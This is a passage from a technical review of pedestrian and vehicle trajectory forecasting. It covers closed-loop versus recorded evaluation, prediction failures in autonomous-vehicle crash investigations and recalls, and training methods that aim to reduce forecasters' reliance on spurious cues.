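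### The viewpoint of a mobile robot

The pedestrian recordings in ETH-UCY come from fixed cameras above the scene. A robot's sensors are closer to people's height, so people block one another from view more often, and the robot also moves. If the error in its heading estimate changes by one degree between measurements 0.4 seconds apart, a person standing still 10 m away seems to move 0.17 m sideways, a speed of 0.44 m/s. Training on overhead recordings does not expose a forecaster to such errors, which affect everyone in view at once.

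*ChairNav (2026)* tests forecasts from a robotic wheelchair on pavements. The model predicts the wheelchair's own path over the next three seconds, so the test does not measure how well a robot forecasts pedestrians. It uses 2,185 short recordings: 641 in which the user moved left, 836 roughly straight and 708 right. A user counts as moving left or right if they are 10 cm to that side after three seconds.

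The test measures sideways error separately from ADE because a small sideways error can take a wheelchair off the pavement. This separation also helps in studying path shrinkage, since a straight path that is half as long as it should be has forward error but no sideways error.

When the model drives, *ChairNav* counts how often the user takes over and measures the share of time the model is in control. A takeover is a more practical sign of trouble than a forecast error, but it does not show the cause. A user may take over because the wheelchair has stopped for no reason or because it is heading for the kerb.

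### Forecast error and driving quality

Recordings cannot show how other road users would have reacted if the car had acted differently. Suppose that in a recording, the car keeps its speed and a cyclist waits. On the road, a forecaster predicts that the cyclist will pull out, so the car slows down and the cyclist uses the gap. The forecast was correct, but a test against the recording would count it as an error. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls this difference between recorded and actual driving the dynamics gap.

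In one study, eight forecasters each guided a simulated car in 50 scenarios. The car used either a simple planner, RVO, or a more advanced one, DESPOT, which accounts for uncertainty and other road users' reactions. The driving score combined safety, speed and smoothness. Average displacement error (ADE) on recorded simulator data had no significant correlation with this score for either planner. With DESPOT, forecasters with larger errors tended to produce higher driving scores. ADE measured while the car was driving predicted the driving score better, especially with RVO.

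The paper attributes 77 per cent of the mismatch with RVO, and 70 per cent with DESPOT, to the dynamics gap. These figures are changes in a correlation coefficient, so they can't be read as shares of the mismatch. With RVO, the same calculation gives another 70 per cent for scoring several paths instead of one, and the two add up to 147 per cent.

A slow forecaster also leaves the planner less time to find a good path. When the DESPOT planner ran in real time, the constant-velocity forecast scored 0.753 and a neural network called LaneGCN scored 0.637. When DESPOT had 30 times as long for each step, the scores were 0.761 and 0.742.

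Bouzidi and colleagues ran a similar comparison in their 50 interactive nuPlan scenes. The MPCC planner uses only the most likely path of each road user, while RBMPCC prepares separate plans for several possible paths. The table gives the driving score, where 1 is best, and minADE during the simulation.

| Forecaster | minADE | Score with MPCC | Score with RBMPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| True recorded future | 0 m | 0.746 | 0.881 |
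| Wayformer | 0.87 m | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| Wayformer, reduced | 0.88 m | 0.693 | 0.836 |
| MTR | 0.94 m | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR, reduced | 0.98 m | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| AutoBot | 1.07 m | 0.585 | 0.790 |
| AutoBot, reduced | 1.18 m | 0.580 | 0.805 |
| Simple motion rules | 2.93 m (one path), 1.52 m (six paths) | 0.697 | 0.748 |

With MPCC, simple motion rules did as well as the best neural networks, although they led to more collisions. With RBMPCC, every network did better than the simple rules, but the most accurate network did not lead to the best driving. Large differences in accuracy can therefore matter when the planner can use the extra paths, but differences of a few centimetres do not. With only 50 scenes, one collision changes the collision rate by two percentage points, so the ranking of the networks is uncertain.

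The dynamics gap cannot fully explain these results, because the other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that unstable forecasts are part of the reason. AutoBot's predictions changed most from one moment to the next, and with MPCC this made the car replan often and drive jerkily. Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between this kind of instability and driving quality, but with different planners.

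*Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025) reports that across 9,059 nuScenes scenarios, smaller forecast errors went with worse driving scores for each of three forecasters, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.40 in size. Each correlation compares different scenes with the same forecaster, so it does not show that a more accurate forecaster makes a car drive worse. In slow, dense traffic, for example, forecast errors are small because nobody moves far, but the car also makes slow progress and brakes often. It fits this explanation that smaller errors went with slower travel and rougher motion but had almost no relation to collisions.

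Newer evidence also suggests that the closeness of the car's own planned path to the human path is a poor guide to driving performance. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization (2026)* compares drives by VaVAM, the video-based model from the earlier obstacle tests. Plans from drives that ended in a collision were a median of 1.2 m from the human path, compared with 2.0 m for completed drives. This comparison, too, is between different scenes. Stronger evidence comes from adjusting the planned paths in the same set of scenes. The adjustment moved them by only centimetres relative to the human route but raised the driving score by 16.5 points for VaVAM and 9.5 for UniAD, even though UniAD's ADE got slightly worse.

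The same paper found that planned paths were most likely to cross an obstacle or other forbidden area about 2.5 seconds ahead, where the rate was 8.2 per cent, compared with 3.5 per cent at the endpoint. FDE measures error only at the endpoint, so it does not capture crossings in the middle of the path.

*REINS (2026)* found that more accurate predictions went with a higher reward for safe and efficient driving in simulated highway, merging, roundabout and intersection scenarios. This seems to contradict the earlier findings, but the study measured error against the paths that vehicles actually followed in the simulation, much like the closed-loop ADE that Tran and colleagues found useful. In both studies, accuracy mattered when researchers measured it in the situations that the car's own driving created.

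Closed-loop tests can also show when a car is safe only because it hardly moves. *WorkIng (2026)*, a benchmark for motorway work zones, points out that a replayed recording fixes the car's progress in advance, so replay cannot show a trade-off between progress and safety. The two planners it tested had closed-loop scores too close to tell them apart.

### A paired test to find the cue

A worse result in any of these tests does not show which cue caused it. Replacing corrected tracks with a tracker's output changes the jitter, which vehicles are missing and the length of the histories all at once. Moving from Waymo to Argoverse 2 changes the streets, the noise and the choice of target agents. In closed-loop driving, a lower score may come from the planner rather than the forecasting model.

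In *Robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles*, Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024) divide robustness tests into those that use selected parts of the data, such as one city, and those that use altered copies of it. Selected data contain real behaviour but never show the same scene under two conditions. Altered copies allow that comparison, although simulated behaviour may be unrealistic.

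A paired test could avoid both problems by keeping the observed motion fixed and changing one other input to a value that occurs in real use. The test suggested earlier, which raises a tracker's reported uncertainty without changing the positions, would qualify if the raised value came from a real, noisier tracker.

Some change in the forecast would be reasonable when uncertainty rises, because a forecaster that gives less weight to the measured speed should move towards a typical walking speed. This shortens the path of a fast walker and lengthens that of a slow one. If higher uncertainty shortens both, the forecaster either has learned to associate noise with short paths or is reacting to an unfamiliar value. As with the planted noise cue, testing unusually low uncertainty values would help separate these explanations.

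The results should include the signed change in path length, the sideways shift and the change in each manoeuvre's likelihood, because minADE can hide all three. Each test also needs a matching pair in which the changed input *should* matter, such as a car ahead that either keeps its speed or starts to brake. A context-free model would pass the uncertainty test but fail on this pair.

Jitter in the coordinates is harder to test because changing it also changes the observed motion. Researchers can hold only the true motion fixed, so some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. A second forecaster trained on the noisier tracks would give an estimate of that loss, as the retrained DeMo did for short histories.

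The same pairs could then run in closed loop with one planner to test whether a specific cue leads to a specific danger. For example, the uncertainty input might shorten a pedestrian's predicted path and make the car brake later.

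## What crash investigations and recalls show

Official records describe several crashes in which an automated car wrongly predicted what another road user would do. None establishes that a trained forecaster had learned a spurious cue. In the best-documented case, a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the forecast failed because of rules that engineers had written into the software. In recall filings, Cruise, Waymo and Zoox have also attributed collisions to wrong predictions, but the filings rarely identify the input that led to the error.

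### Tempe, 2018: a forecast that kept resetting

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The car approached at about 45 mph and hit her at 39 mph. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, reconstructed the crash from the car's recorded data.

The software gave each object a label, such as vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other", and used the label to assign a likely goal. For example, it generally gave an object labelled as a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It then predicted a path from this goal and the object's earlier positions. But the software ignored those earlier positions whenever the label changed, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving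 System and Pedestrian* (2019). Objects labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
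| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, fully in its path |

The woman was crossing the road the whole time, but the software repeatedly went back to predicting that she would not move. This is the most extreme form of path shrinkage. The software discarded what it had recorded about her while it was still tracking her, which differs from a case where the sensors lose a car behind a lorry.

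The resets explain only part of the error. When a label lasted long enough for the software to use some history, it predicted that she would move along the left lane with the traffic instead of across the road, because of the goal attached to the label. The software could use the observed velocity of a pedestrian outside a crosswalk to predict a crossing, but only if it kept labelling her a pedestrian, which it never did. A constant-velocity forecast, which ignores labels, would probably have pointed across the road.

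A trained classifier may have produced the unstable labels, but engineers decided how a changed label would affect the forecast. The Tempe crash therefore shows how much harm a failed forecast can do, but it is not evidence that a model learned a spurious cue.

The delay left the car too little room to stop. Uber's software normally limited braking to 7 m/s² and built it up gradually. Within those limits, stopping from 45 mph takes about 42 m. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 m from the point of impact, so a correct forecast then would have left just enough distance. When the software first predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 m remained.

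Another rule then suppressed braking for one second to avoid hard stops for false alarms. After that second, the software could no longer prevent the crash within its braking limits, so it only sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

The NTSB named the safety operator's failure to watch the road, not the forecast, as the probable cause. She was looking at her phone. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, the braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

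After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to consider that pedestrians may cross away from crosswalks. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the newer software labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted the crossing and braked in time. The simulation does not isolate the effect of keeping the history, because the newer software also differed in how it labelled her and which goals it considered possible. Rerunning the old software, changed only so that it no longer discarded the history when the label changed, would isolate that effect.

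### Cruise, 2023: the hidden front of a bus

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. The Robot Report put the car's speed at about 10 mph. The bus had pulled out of a stop ahead of the car, and its rear section then hid its front section. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow. But the bus was slowing down, and the car braked too late.

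Cruise filed this report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The recall covered 300 copies of the driving software, which Cruise had already updated two days after the crash.

The joint ties the two halves of the bus together, so the front section's movement affects the rear and is not a spurious cue in the usual sense. The prediction failed because an outdated estimate of the front's movement outweighed the visible slowing of the rear. The predicted path was too long, the opposite of the error in Tempe.

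Cruise does not state whether the software learned this dependence or an engineer wrote it. The software release that introduced the fault, on 12 January 2023, could have contained a retrained network, a new rule or both. The quick repair is only weak evidence that the fault was in a rule. Adding a check is often faster than retraining and retesting a network, but a hand-written check can also compensate for a fault in a learned model.

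### Waymo, 2024: a pickup towed at an angle

Two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix on 11 December 2023, several minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving in the central turning lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right, where the Waymo cars were approaching from behind. Both cars hit the pickup at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

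Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) covers 444 vehicles and attributes their collisions with a pickup being towed backwards to an incorrect prediction of the pickup's motion. The pickup's rearmost axle, presumably its front axle, was steered to one side, so the pickup kept travelling at an angle instead of falling in behind the tow truck.

The filing does not describe the predicted path, so the cue can only be inferred. The forecaster may have predicted that the pickup would move the way it was pointing, as cars normally do. Or it may have classified the pickup as a towed vehicle and predicted that it would swing in behind the tow truck. Both assumptions are nearly always right but fail here. Either could have been learned from recordings or written by an engineer as a motion rule.

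The second collision makes a random glitch less likely, because two cars misjudged the same unusual vehicle. It doesn't help distinguish between the explanations, since the pickup's angle and its position relative to the tow truck were probably much the same both times. To tell them apart, researchers could keep the pickup's recorded positions, rotate only its reported orientation to match its direction of travel, and check whether the old software's forecast improved.

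### Other recalls that involve prediction

An earlier Cruise filing comes closest to identifying a cue. In June 2022, a Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic when another car approached in a right-turn lane at about 40 mph, where the limit was 25. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), the software predicted that the oncoming car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, and braked hard in the junction. The other car left the turning lane, went straight and hit the back of the Cruise car.

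Cruise argued that the lane reasonably indicated a right turn. Lane markings are useful evidence because most drivers obey them, but the car's speed was evidence against a right turn. At 40 mph, a turn with a radius of 15 m would require a sideways acceleration of about 21 m/s², more than twice that of gravity, so the driver would have had to brake hard first. The forecaster may have given the lane too much weight. But Cruise also wrote that the software was choosing between two risks and tried to avoid the more serious collision, so the planner may have braked for a turn to which the forecaster had assigned a lower probability.

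In 2025, Zoox recalled 270 vehicles after one of its robotaxis collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. The car had crept out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stopped. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) cites an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the lane. According to Carrier Management (2025), the robotaxi slowed and steered right in anticipation, while the other driver stopped to let it pass.

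The forecaster may have missed a real cause here instead of relying on a false one, because the approaching robotaxi gave the driver a reason to stop. Zoox also found that the problem occurred only above 40 mph, and the filing is compatible with two explanations for that threshold. A car has less time to recover from a wrong forecast at higher speeds, which could explain the threshold without any spurious cue. The forecaster might also have learned to predict differently at high speed, if it receives ego status as an input.

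Zoox filed a separate recall that year after two crashes in April 2024 in which motorcycles ran into the back of its test vehicles. Zoox reported that in one crash, the software "incorrectly anticipated a collision" with a motorcycle moving between lanes and braked too hard. The company filed the recall although it told NHTSA that it did not consider either problem a defect.

Cruise also recalled its software in 2024 over unexpected braking. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* mentions reduced sensor precision when other road users follow closely, and wrongly perceived risks ahead. The reduced precision is the closest match in the filings to the planted noise cue. It could have changed the forecast of the vehicle behind or triggered a separate safety rule.

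Most of the newer recalls concern other faults:

- Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) covers robotaxis that could lose track of a person lying beside them and drive off. This is a detection and tracking failure.
- Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers cars that entered motorway construction zones, either without recognising them or because they gave priority to avoiding other hazards.
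- Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) covers 223 test vehicles that could move into a neighbouring lane without yielding. Avride describes wrong manoeuvres made "with high confidence", but does not mention a wrong forecast of the other vehicle.
- In November 2026, Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles because of closed motorway lanes and police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

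A wrong forecast could still have contributed to some of these events. A car that moves into an occupied lane may have predicted that the other driver would make room, or its planner may have accepted too small a gap.

### Why the records rarely identify a cue

Recall filings have a field for the cause of the defect, but companies often don't give one. The Cruise bus filing and the Waymo pickup filing both say "NR", for "not reported". In *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024), a letter to Waymo about the pickup recall, NHTSA asked for details of the affected component and how Waymo had determined which vehicles to include, but not for the missing cause. Waymo's filing from two days later includes the requested details and still gives no cause. Zoox filled in the field after the Las Vegas crash, but only by restating that the prediction was wrong and too confident.

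Crash reports have a different gap, because they would not include a forecast that misses a right turn but causes no crash. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* lists the outcomes that require a report, including a death, a trip to hospital, an inflated air bag or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. Maxwell (2026) notes in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* that Arizona lawmakers proposed making companies report near misses, but the bill failed.

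The published narratives describe the vehicles' movements but not the software's predictions. One from July 2026, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, describes a crash in Miami Beach. A passenger car making a U-turn struck a cyclist, and the bicycle then slid into a stationary Waymo. The narrative gives these movements in detail but contains no predicted paths. The public version also omits the day and the street names.

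The records also do not show how often the same input did no harm. Cruise's 2022 filing unusually gives a count of one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns. This is a collision rate for left turns and does not measure how many other forecasts were wrong or how many cars in right-turn lanes went straight.

A software update is also weak evidence that a company found the cause. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because cars that had stopped for a school bus could start moving again too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) refers to features designed to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles such as buses, so the company itself pointed towards a design choice. NHTSA opened a query into the recall in November 2026. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the date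 Waymo said the fix was fully installed.

### What companies would have to disclose

Investigators could compile the Tempe table because Uber gave them the recorded labels, predictions and planned actions. An equivalent record for a learned forecaster would need to include its inputs and every path it predicted, with likelihoods, for several seconds before the crash. In the 2022 Cruise case, the likelihoods would show whether the forecaster had assigned any probability to the oncoming car going straight.

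Companies would also have to disclose which parts of the software were trained, which were written as rules, and which the repair changed. For a trained part, the public would need to know how common the situation was in the training data. If nearly every towed vehicle in Waymo's recordings followed directly behind its tow truck, a learned association would be more plausible.

Even with a complete log, the company would have to run a paired test on the recorded scene to identify a cue, first with the old software and then with the repaired version. For the bus, it could delete the front section from the history and check whether the forecast then followed the slowing rear.

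NHTSA may already have some of this information. In July 2024, Zoox answered a formal information request from the agency about the motorcycle crashes, and the two discussed the data in several later meetings. Zoox's public chronology lists the dates of these exchanges but not the technical answers.

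## Changing the training to remove the dependence

Retraining can show why a forecaster made a wrong prediction, which incident records cannot do. If a change in training makes a forecaster less sensitive to irrelevant road users, that is evidence about where the sensitivity came from. As in the deletion tests, a lower Abs(Δ) means little unless the study also reports the forecaster's response to relevant road users and its error on unaltered scenes. Few studies report all three, and for some methods that their designers call causal, a better average score is almost the only evidence.

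### More data and altered data

Roelofs and colleagues trained one version of MultiPath++ on growing shares of the Waymo data, then deleted all non-causal agents from the test scenes.

| Share of training data | minADE before deletion | Abs(Δ) | Abs(Δ) relative to minADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.222 m | 0.448 m | 37.0% |
| 20% | 1.039 m | 0.386 m | 37.2% |
| 50% | 0.947 m | 0.266 m | 28.0% |
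| 80% | 0.901 m | 0.236 m | 26.2% |
| 100% | 0.900 m | 0.226 m | 25.1% |

The first doubling of the training data made the forecasts more accurate but left the relative sensitivity unchanged. The last doubling, from 50 to 100 per cent of the data, lowered Abs(Δ) by 15 per cent. If that rate continued, ten times as much data would still leave an Abs(Δ) of about 0.13 m. More recordings average out chance correlations, but they do not remove a correlation that holds throughout the cities where the cars drove, such as the one between parked cars and slow traffic.

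Another option is to break the link by deleting road users at random during training. Roelofs and colleagues tried three versions of this, each with a 10 per cent chance of deletion. Context agents are road users whose paths the model does not have to predict in the benchmark.

| Training | minADE before deletion | Abs(Δ) | Abs(Δ) relative to minADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.900 m | 0.226 m | 25.1% |
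| Any context agents dropped | 0.948 m | 0.209 m | 22.0% |
| Stationary context agents dropped | 0.819 m | 0.183 m | 22.3% |
| Comparison model for the labels | 0.395 m | 0.150 m | 38.0% |
| Labelled non-causal agents dropped | 0.373 m | 0.138 m | 37.0% |

The last two rows come from a separate experiment with different training and test scenes, so they are comparable only with each other.

Dropping stationary agents during training lowered both the sensitivity and the ordinary error. A likely explanation is that parked cars became a less dependable clue, so the model relied on them less. Familiarity with empty streets is unlikely to be the whole reason, because a training scene with 50 parked cars keeps about 45 of them, whereas the test removes 87 per cent of all road users. Dropping context agents of any kind, moving or stationary, raised the ordinary error by 5 per cent, perhaps because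 some of the deleted agents had caused the target agent's behaviour.

Human labels barely changed the relative sensitivity, although they should work better than a rule about stationary agents. This result is only weak evidence against using labels. The labels existed only for the validation scenes, so Roelofs and colleagues moved about 30,000 of those scenes into a training set of almost half a million. The researchers also appear to have trained the comparison model on copies of these scenes with non-causal agents already removed. If so, the last two rows measure only the effect of extra random dropping.

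### A gate on each neighbour

*Curb Your Attention* changes the network instead of the data. Its forecaster, CRiTIC, first encodes each road user separately. A second network then gives every pair of road users a gate value between 0 and 1, meant to indicate whether one influences the other. The gates control what the attention layers pass on:

output = Σ φ_j a_j v_j + α Σ φ_j (1 − a_j) n_j,

where φ_j is the ordinary attention weight on neighbour j, a_j is its gate, v_j its features and n_j random noise. The noise scale α is positive in training and zero in use.

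Suppose a cyclist has an attention weight of 0.6 and a gate of 1, and a parked van has an attention weight of 0.4 and a gate of 0.1. The cyclist's features pass with their full weight of 0.6. The van's features pass with a weight of 0.04, and noise fills the remaining 0.36. Attending to a neighbour with a closed gate therefore makes the forecast worse. A further penalty keeps most gates closed, so training opens the ones that improve the forecast most.

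This selects neighbours that are useful for prediction, whether or not they are causes. The method builds on Granger causality, in which X counts as a cause of Y if X's past improves forecasts of Y beyond what Y's own past provides. Parked cars that correlate with slow traffic pass this test in the training data.

The researchers can set the share of open links after training. The table compares two of these settings with MTR, the forecaster CRiTIC is based on, after all non-causal agents are deleted.

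| Forecaster | Links kept | minADE before deletion | Abs(Δ) | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR, ego vehicle only | all | 0.339 m | 0.073 m | 21.5% |
| CRiTIC, ego vehicle only | 20% | 0.362 m | 0.058 m | 16.0% |
| CRiTIC, ego vehicle only | 4% | 0.389 m | 0.039 m | 9.9% |
| MTR, also other agents | all | 0.384 m | 0.075 m | 19.5% |
| CRiTIC, also other agents | 20% | 0.395 m | 0.061 m | 15.4% |
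| CRiTIC, also other agents | 4% | 0.426 m | 0.040 m | 9.4% |

The paper's headline improvement of 54 per cent is the reduction from 21.5 to 9.9 per cent. The improvement is smaller in metres, at 47 per cent, because the percentages are relative to ordinary error, which is larger for CRiTIC. The setting that produced this improvement reduces accuracy for the ego vehicle by 15 per cent. On the standard Waymo validation task, which scores predictions for other road users, CRiTIC was slightly more accurate than MTR (0.598 m against 0.605 m).

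Comparing CRiTIC with a version that lacks the gating network is fairer, since the rest of the architecture stays the same. Adding the gating network reduced the relative change from 23.6 to 15.7 per cent and raised the ordinary error by only 1.5 per cent. CRiTIC also stayed more robust than the other models when the researchers opened every gate after training, so the training itself had changed how the network used information about neighbouring agents.

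It is less clear that the gates learned which agents matter. They scored 0.373 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the human labels. Random choice would score roughly 0.13, the average share of causal agents. The paper doesn't test removing causal agents, so CRiTIC may also have become less responsive to them, including the cyclist ahead.

CRiTIC's results in new places need similarly careful interpretation. The researchers trained the model on some locations and road types in INTERACTION, a driving dataset from 11 sites, and tested it on others.

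| Forecaster | ADE, familiar | ADE, new | FDE, familiar | FDE, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0.14 m | 0.42 m | 0.34 m | 1.07 m |
| CRiTIC | 0.19 m | 0.39 m | 0.51 m | 1.07 m |

CRiTIC narrows the gap in ADE between familiar and new places from 0.28 to 0.20 m, which the paper presents as a 29 per cent improvement in generalisation. But 5 of those 8 centimetres come from CRiTIC's higher error in familiar places, as does the entire reduction in the FDE gap.

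### Separating features inside the network

*CaDeT* (Pourkeshavarz, Zhang and Rasouli, 2024) splits the network's representation of a scene into a causal part and a spurious part. (It is unrelated to CADET, Guo and colleagues' audit of a planner.) The causal part weights neighbours by their attention scores, and the spurious part uses the same scores with the sign reversed. Two neighbours with scores of 2 and 0 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12 in the causal part, and these weights are swapped in the spurious part.

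During training, the method repeatedly disturbs the spurious part with random values, drawn from the range of variation within the training batch. It then minimises

L + λ · Var(L′),

where L is the prediction error from the causal part alone, and L′ is the error when the disturbed spurious part is also present. If three disturbances give errors of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4, the variance is about 0.11. If all three give 1.0, it is zero. In use, the forecaster keeps only the causal part.

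This method has the same weakness as the gates. The attention weights determine which part a neighbour belongs to, and a coincidental cue that helps in training receives high attention. The cue would then end up mostly in the causal part, which the method never disturbs.

CaDeT has the best reported deletion result of these methods. Abs(Δ) was 0.026 m, or 8 per cent of the original error, when the model trained on all agents, and 10 per cent of the original error when it trained on the ego vehicle alone. Its ordinary error was also lower than MTR's, at 0.312 m against 0.384 m with training on all agents. However, the paper does not repeat the deletion test without the causal components. It removes them only in a test of average accuracy on Argoverse 2, where minADE was 0.93 m without them and 0.71 m with them. CaDeT's robustness could therefore come from another part of its design.

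Some of the paper's other numbers cannot be right. An average of absolute changes cannot be smaller than the change in the average, but in a test with deliberately harmful changes to the observed tracks, CaDeT's minADE rises by 0.140 m while its reported Abs(Δ) is 0.087 m. Several other entries in that test have the same problem, including some for the competing model, Forecast-MAE. The deletion results do not have this inconsistency, but they use the same measure.

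The test in unseen cities is also hard to interpret. When CaDeT was trained on three cities of Argoverse 2 and tested on the others, its error was 0.638 m, lower than the 0.713 m it had when trained and tested on all the cities. Forecast-MAE's error rose on the same split, from 0.837 m to 0.897 m, so easier test cities don't readily explain CaDeT's improvement.

### Charging for information about neighbours

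*Super Agents and Confounders* adds a filter, the conditional information bottleneck, between the part of a forecaster that encodes the neighbours and the part that predicts the path. Its training objective is to minimise

−I(Y; T | X₂) + β · I(X₁; T | X₂).

X₁ stands for the neighbours' features, X₂ for the target agent's own features, T for the compressed version of X₁ that the filter lets through, and Y for the future path. I(A; B | C) is the information that A and B share beyond what C provides. The first term rewards information that improves the forecast, the second penalizes all information that passes the filter, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

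Suppose β is 0.1 and passing on each feature takes 2 bits, which adds 0.2 to the loss. A feature of a cyclist that improves the forecast by 0.5 bits lowers the loss by 0.3 overall, so the filter keeps it. A feature of a distant van that improves the forecast by 0.1 bits raises the loss by 0.1, so the filter discards it. But if such vans usually appeared with slow traffic in the training data, the van's feature might also improve the forecast by 0.5 bits, and the filter would keep it.

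The researchers trained MTR and EDA five times each, with and without the bottleneck. The deletion columns give Abs(Δ) as a percentage of the original minADE, with the spread between runs.

| Forecaster | Non-causal agents deleted | Causal agents deleted | minADE, unaltered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 12.7 ± 1.7% | 61.7 ± 6.3% | 0.673 m |
| MTR with bottleneck | 11.6 ± 0.3% | 58.1 ± 1.0% | 0.664 m |
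| EDA | 17.0 ± 0.4% | 72.7 ± 1.5% | 0.654 m |
| EDA with bottleneck | 14.8 ± 0.7% | 65.6 ± 4.7% | 0.640 m |

The bottleneck made both forecasters slightly less sensitive to non-causal agents. The drop is clear for EDA, but for MTR it is smaller than the spread between runs. Sensitivity to causal agents also fell, so selectivity barely improved. The ratio of causal to non-causal sensitivity rose from 4.9 to 5.0 for MTR and from 4.3 to 4.4 for EDA.

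Shapley values support the same conclusion. With the bottleneck, MTR models from different training runs still disagreed about which neighbours helped prediction, and causal agents helped no more often than before. Those that helped in all five runs helped more, though, lowering the negative log-likelihood by about 3 instead of 0.5. The researchers conclude that the method does not improve the models' ability to tell causal agents from the rest.

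The effect on accuracy depends on the forecaster. The bottleneck lowered QEANet's error by 1 per cent, but it did so by about as much when the model received no neighbours, so the improvement did not come from better use of neighbours. It raised the error by 3 per cent for BeTop and 4 per cent for LAformer. LAformer also became about two thirds less sensitive to noise in the observed tracks, but the benefit it got from its neighbours shrank from 0.076 to 0.047 m. Some of that robustness may come from using other road users less.

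### Learning influence from a simulator

The filters all infer relevance from recordings. Rahimi and colleagues instead use the true effects from their simulated pairs of scenes. They write E_i for person i's effect on the ego agent's path.

Their ranking loss trains the network's internal summary of a scene to reflect these effects. Let d_i be the distance between the summary of the full scene and the summary without person i. For two people with E_i smaller than E_j, the loss is

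max(0, d_i − d_j + m),

with a small margin m of 0.001. Suppose person i walks behind the ego agent and has no effect, while person j is coming towards it. If d_i is 0.020 and d_j is 0.015, the order is wrong and the loss is 0.006. Once d_j exceeds d_i by at least the margin, the loss is zero. A simpler contrastive version uses only yes-or-no labels for causal influence.

In simulation, the ranking loss reduced the error in estimated effects for both weak and strong influences. The simulator provides the true effects, so this tests the intended change directly. The loss also improved forecasts in two unfamiliar settings, a denser crowd and a narrow street. The remaining errors were large enough that Rahimi and colleagues doubt such training alone can solve the problem in complex scenes.

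For real pedestrians, they jointly train one network to predict paths in real recordings and rank effects in simulated ones. The table shows the average ADE on ETH-UCY for AutoBots trained with different shares of the real training data.

| Training | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data only | 0.539 m | 0.525 m | 0.517 m |
| Real and simulated paths | 0.542 m | 0.523 m | 0.507 m |
| The same, with non-causal people dropped | 0.539 m | 0.523 m | 0.508 m |
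| Contrastive loss | 0.532 m | 0.520 m | 0.509 m |
| Ranking loss | 0.516 m | 0.499 m | 0.494 m |

A model trained with the ranking loss on a quarter of the real data did as well as one trained without it on all the real data. Dropping non-causal people gave almost no improvement over mixing in simulated paths alone. However, at Univ, one of the five test locations, mixing alone gave a lower error than the ranking loss (0.527 m against 0.539 m with all the data).

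The ranking loss also helped on JRDB, a dataset that a mobile robot recorded among pedestrians. With a different forecaster, the error fell from 0.379 to 0.342 m for a single predicted path and from 0.272 to 0.264 m for the best of five. On basketball data, the ADE of AutoBots fell from 0.562 to 0.544 m.

Nobody can rerun the real scenes, so the claim that causal knowledge carried over to them is based on lower average errors. The advantage over the contrastive loss suggests that the detailed effect sizes matter. Training with the simulated effects assigned to the wrong people would be a stronger check. If accuracy improved just as much, the extra task would be helping for a reason unrelated to causal influence.

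### Vehicle physics in unseen cities

The physics-guided causal model of Zong and colleagues, from February 2026, is meant to reduce forecasts' dependence on map features that differ between cities. It treats the first half of the map features as common to all cities and the second half as specific to one. Training penalises the difference between two forecasts, one made with the second half intact and one with random numbers in its place.

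The network can satisfy this penalty by moving everything useful into the first half, including features specific to the training city. The main experiment trained the model only on data from Pittsburgh, so it could not learn from that data which features change in other cities.

The second component is a set of simple equations for a moving vehicle:

ẋ = v cos θ, ẏ = v sin θ, θ̇ = (v tan δ)/L, v̇ = a.

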